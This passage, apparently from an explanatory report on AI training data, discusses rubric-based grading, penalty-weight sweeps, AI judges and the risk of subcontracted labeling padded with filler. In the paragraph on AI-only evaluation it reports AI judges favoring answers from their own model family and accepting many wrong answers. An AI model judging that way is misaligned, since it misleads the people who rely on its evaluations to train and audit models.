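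The result may not hold for every rubric. A strong model might satisfy most of the criteria even when a prompt makes it write a weaker answer, and lawyers comparing two answers may notice differences in polish that no criterion covers. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, also cites a study of American exams in which an AI judge that used the rubric to compare answers did only as well as one that scored each answer separately.

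Chen, Han and colleagues point out a more general weakness, which is that rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones but distinguish less well among the best. If two answers meet all ten of a rubric's criteria, they get the same score, even though a person may prefer one. As training improves the policy, more pairs tie in this way, so a fixed rubric becomes less useful over time, much as old labels do.

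Comparisons can also help in writing rubrics. The survey describes methods that derive criteria from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and one that updates the criteria during training by comparing the current policy's responses with the reference policy's. Careless automation is risky, though. In one experiment the survey cites, rubrics generated by a simple method cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a judging test from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. In another, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy on 1,147 difficult pairs by an average of 27%.

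A laboratory with rubrics therefore needs fewer human comparisons. It can use the rubric to separate bad answers from acceptable ones and pay people to compare responses that meet every criterion. If people consistently prefer one kind of response among these, the rubric is missing a criterion.

### How budgets go wrong

Labs can easily make the mistake of buying more labels without loosening the penalty, because keeping a setting fixed looks like good experimental practice. Banerjee and colleagues kept the penalty weight β at 0.1 for every budget from $100 to $13,000. This made their runs easier to compare but may have understated what the largest human dataset could do. A lab may have made this mistake if its new policy is hardly better than the old one and no further from the reference policy. It can confirm this by running a new sweep to see whether a weaker penalty now performs best.

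If a laboratory trains on AI labels and then evaluates only with AI judges, it may never notice the mistakes that the judges share. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which an AI judge, given an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three, giving them 8 to 37 points. Chen, Han and colleagues add that AI judges favor answers from their own model family, and in one study accepted as many as half of the wrong ones. A laboratory can catch such mistakes only if it keeps paying for human audits.

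Slow contracts can undo the benefit of online collection, because the model keeps changing while a vendor labels a fixed set of pairs. The laboratory can detect the delay by checking when the responses were generated. Later, fresh labels may also seem to work no better than old ones. The laboratory can avoid this by contracting for annotators' hours instead of a finished dataset, and sending them new pairs each week.

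Large orders also tempt suppliers to cut corners. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order in China that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, or roughly 20 to 45 cents. The first 5% of the data was careful work and the rest was padding. Inspecting only the first delivery would miss this, so buyers should sample the whole order and check whether agreement falls in later batches. Some laboratories also train models with and without each supplier's data, and permanently drop suppliers whose data add nothing. The invented laboratory could run the same test on each purchase, since even a batch of correct labels is a waste of money if it makes no difference to the trained model.
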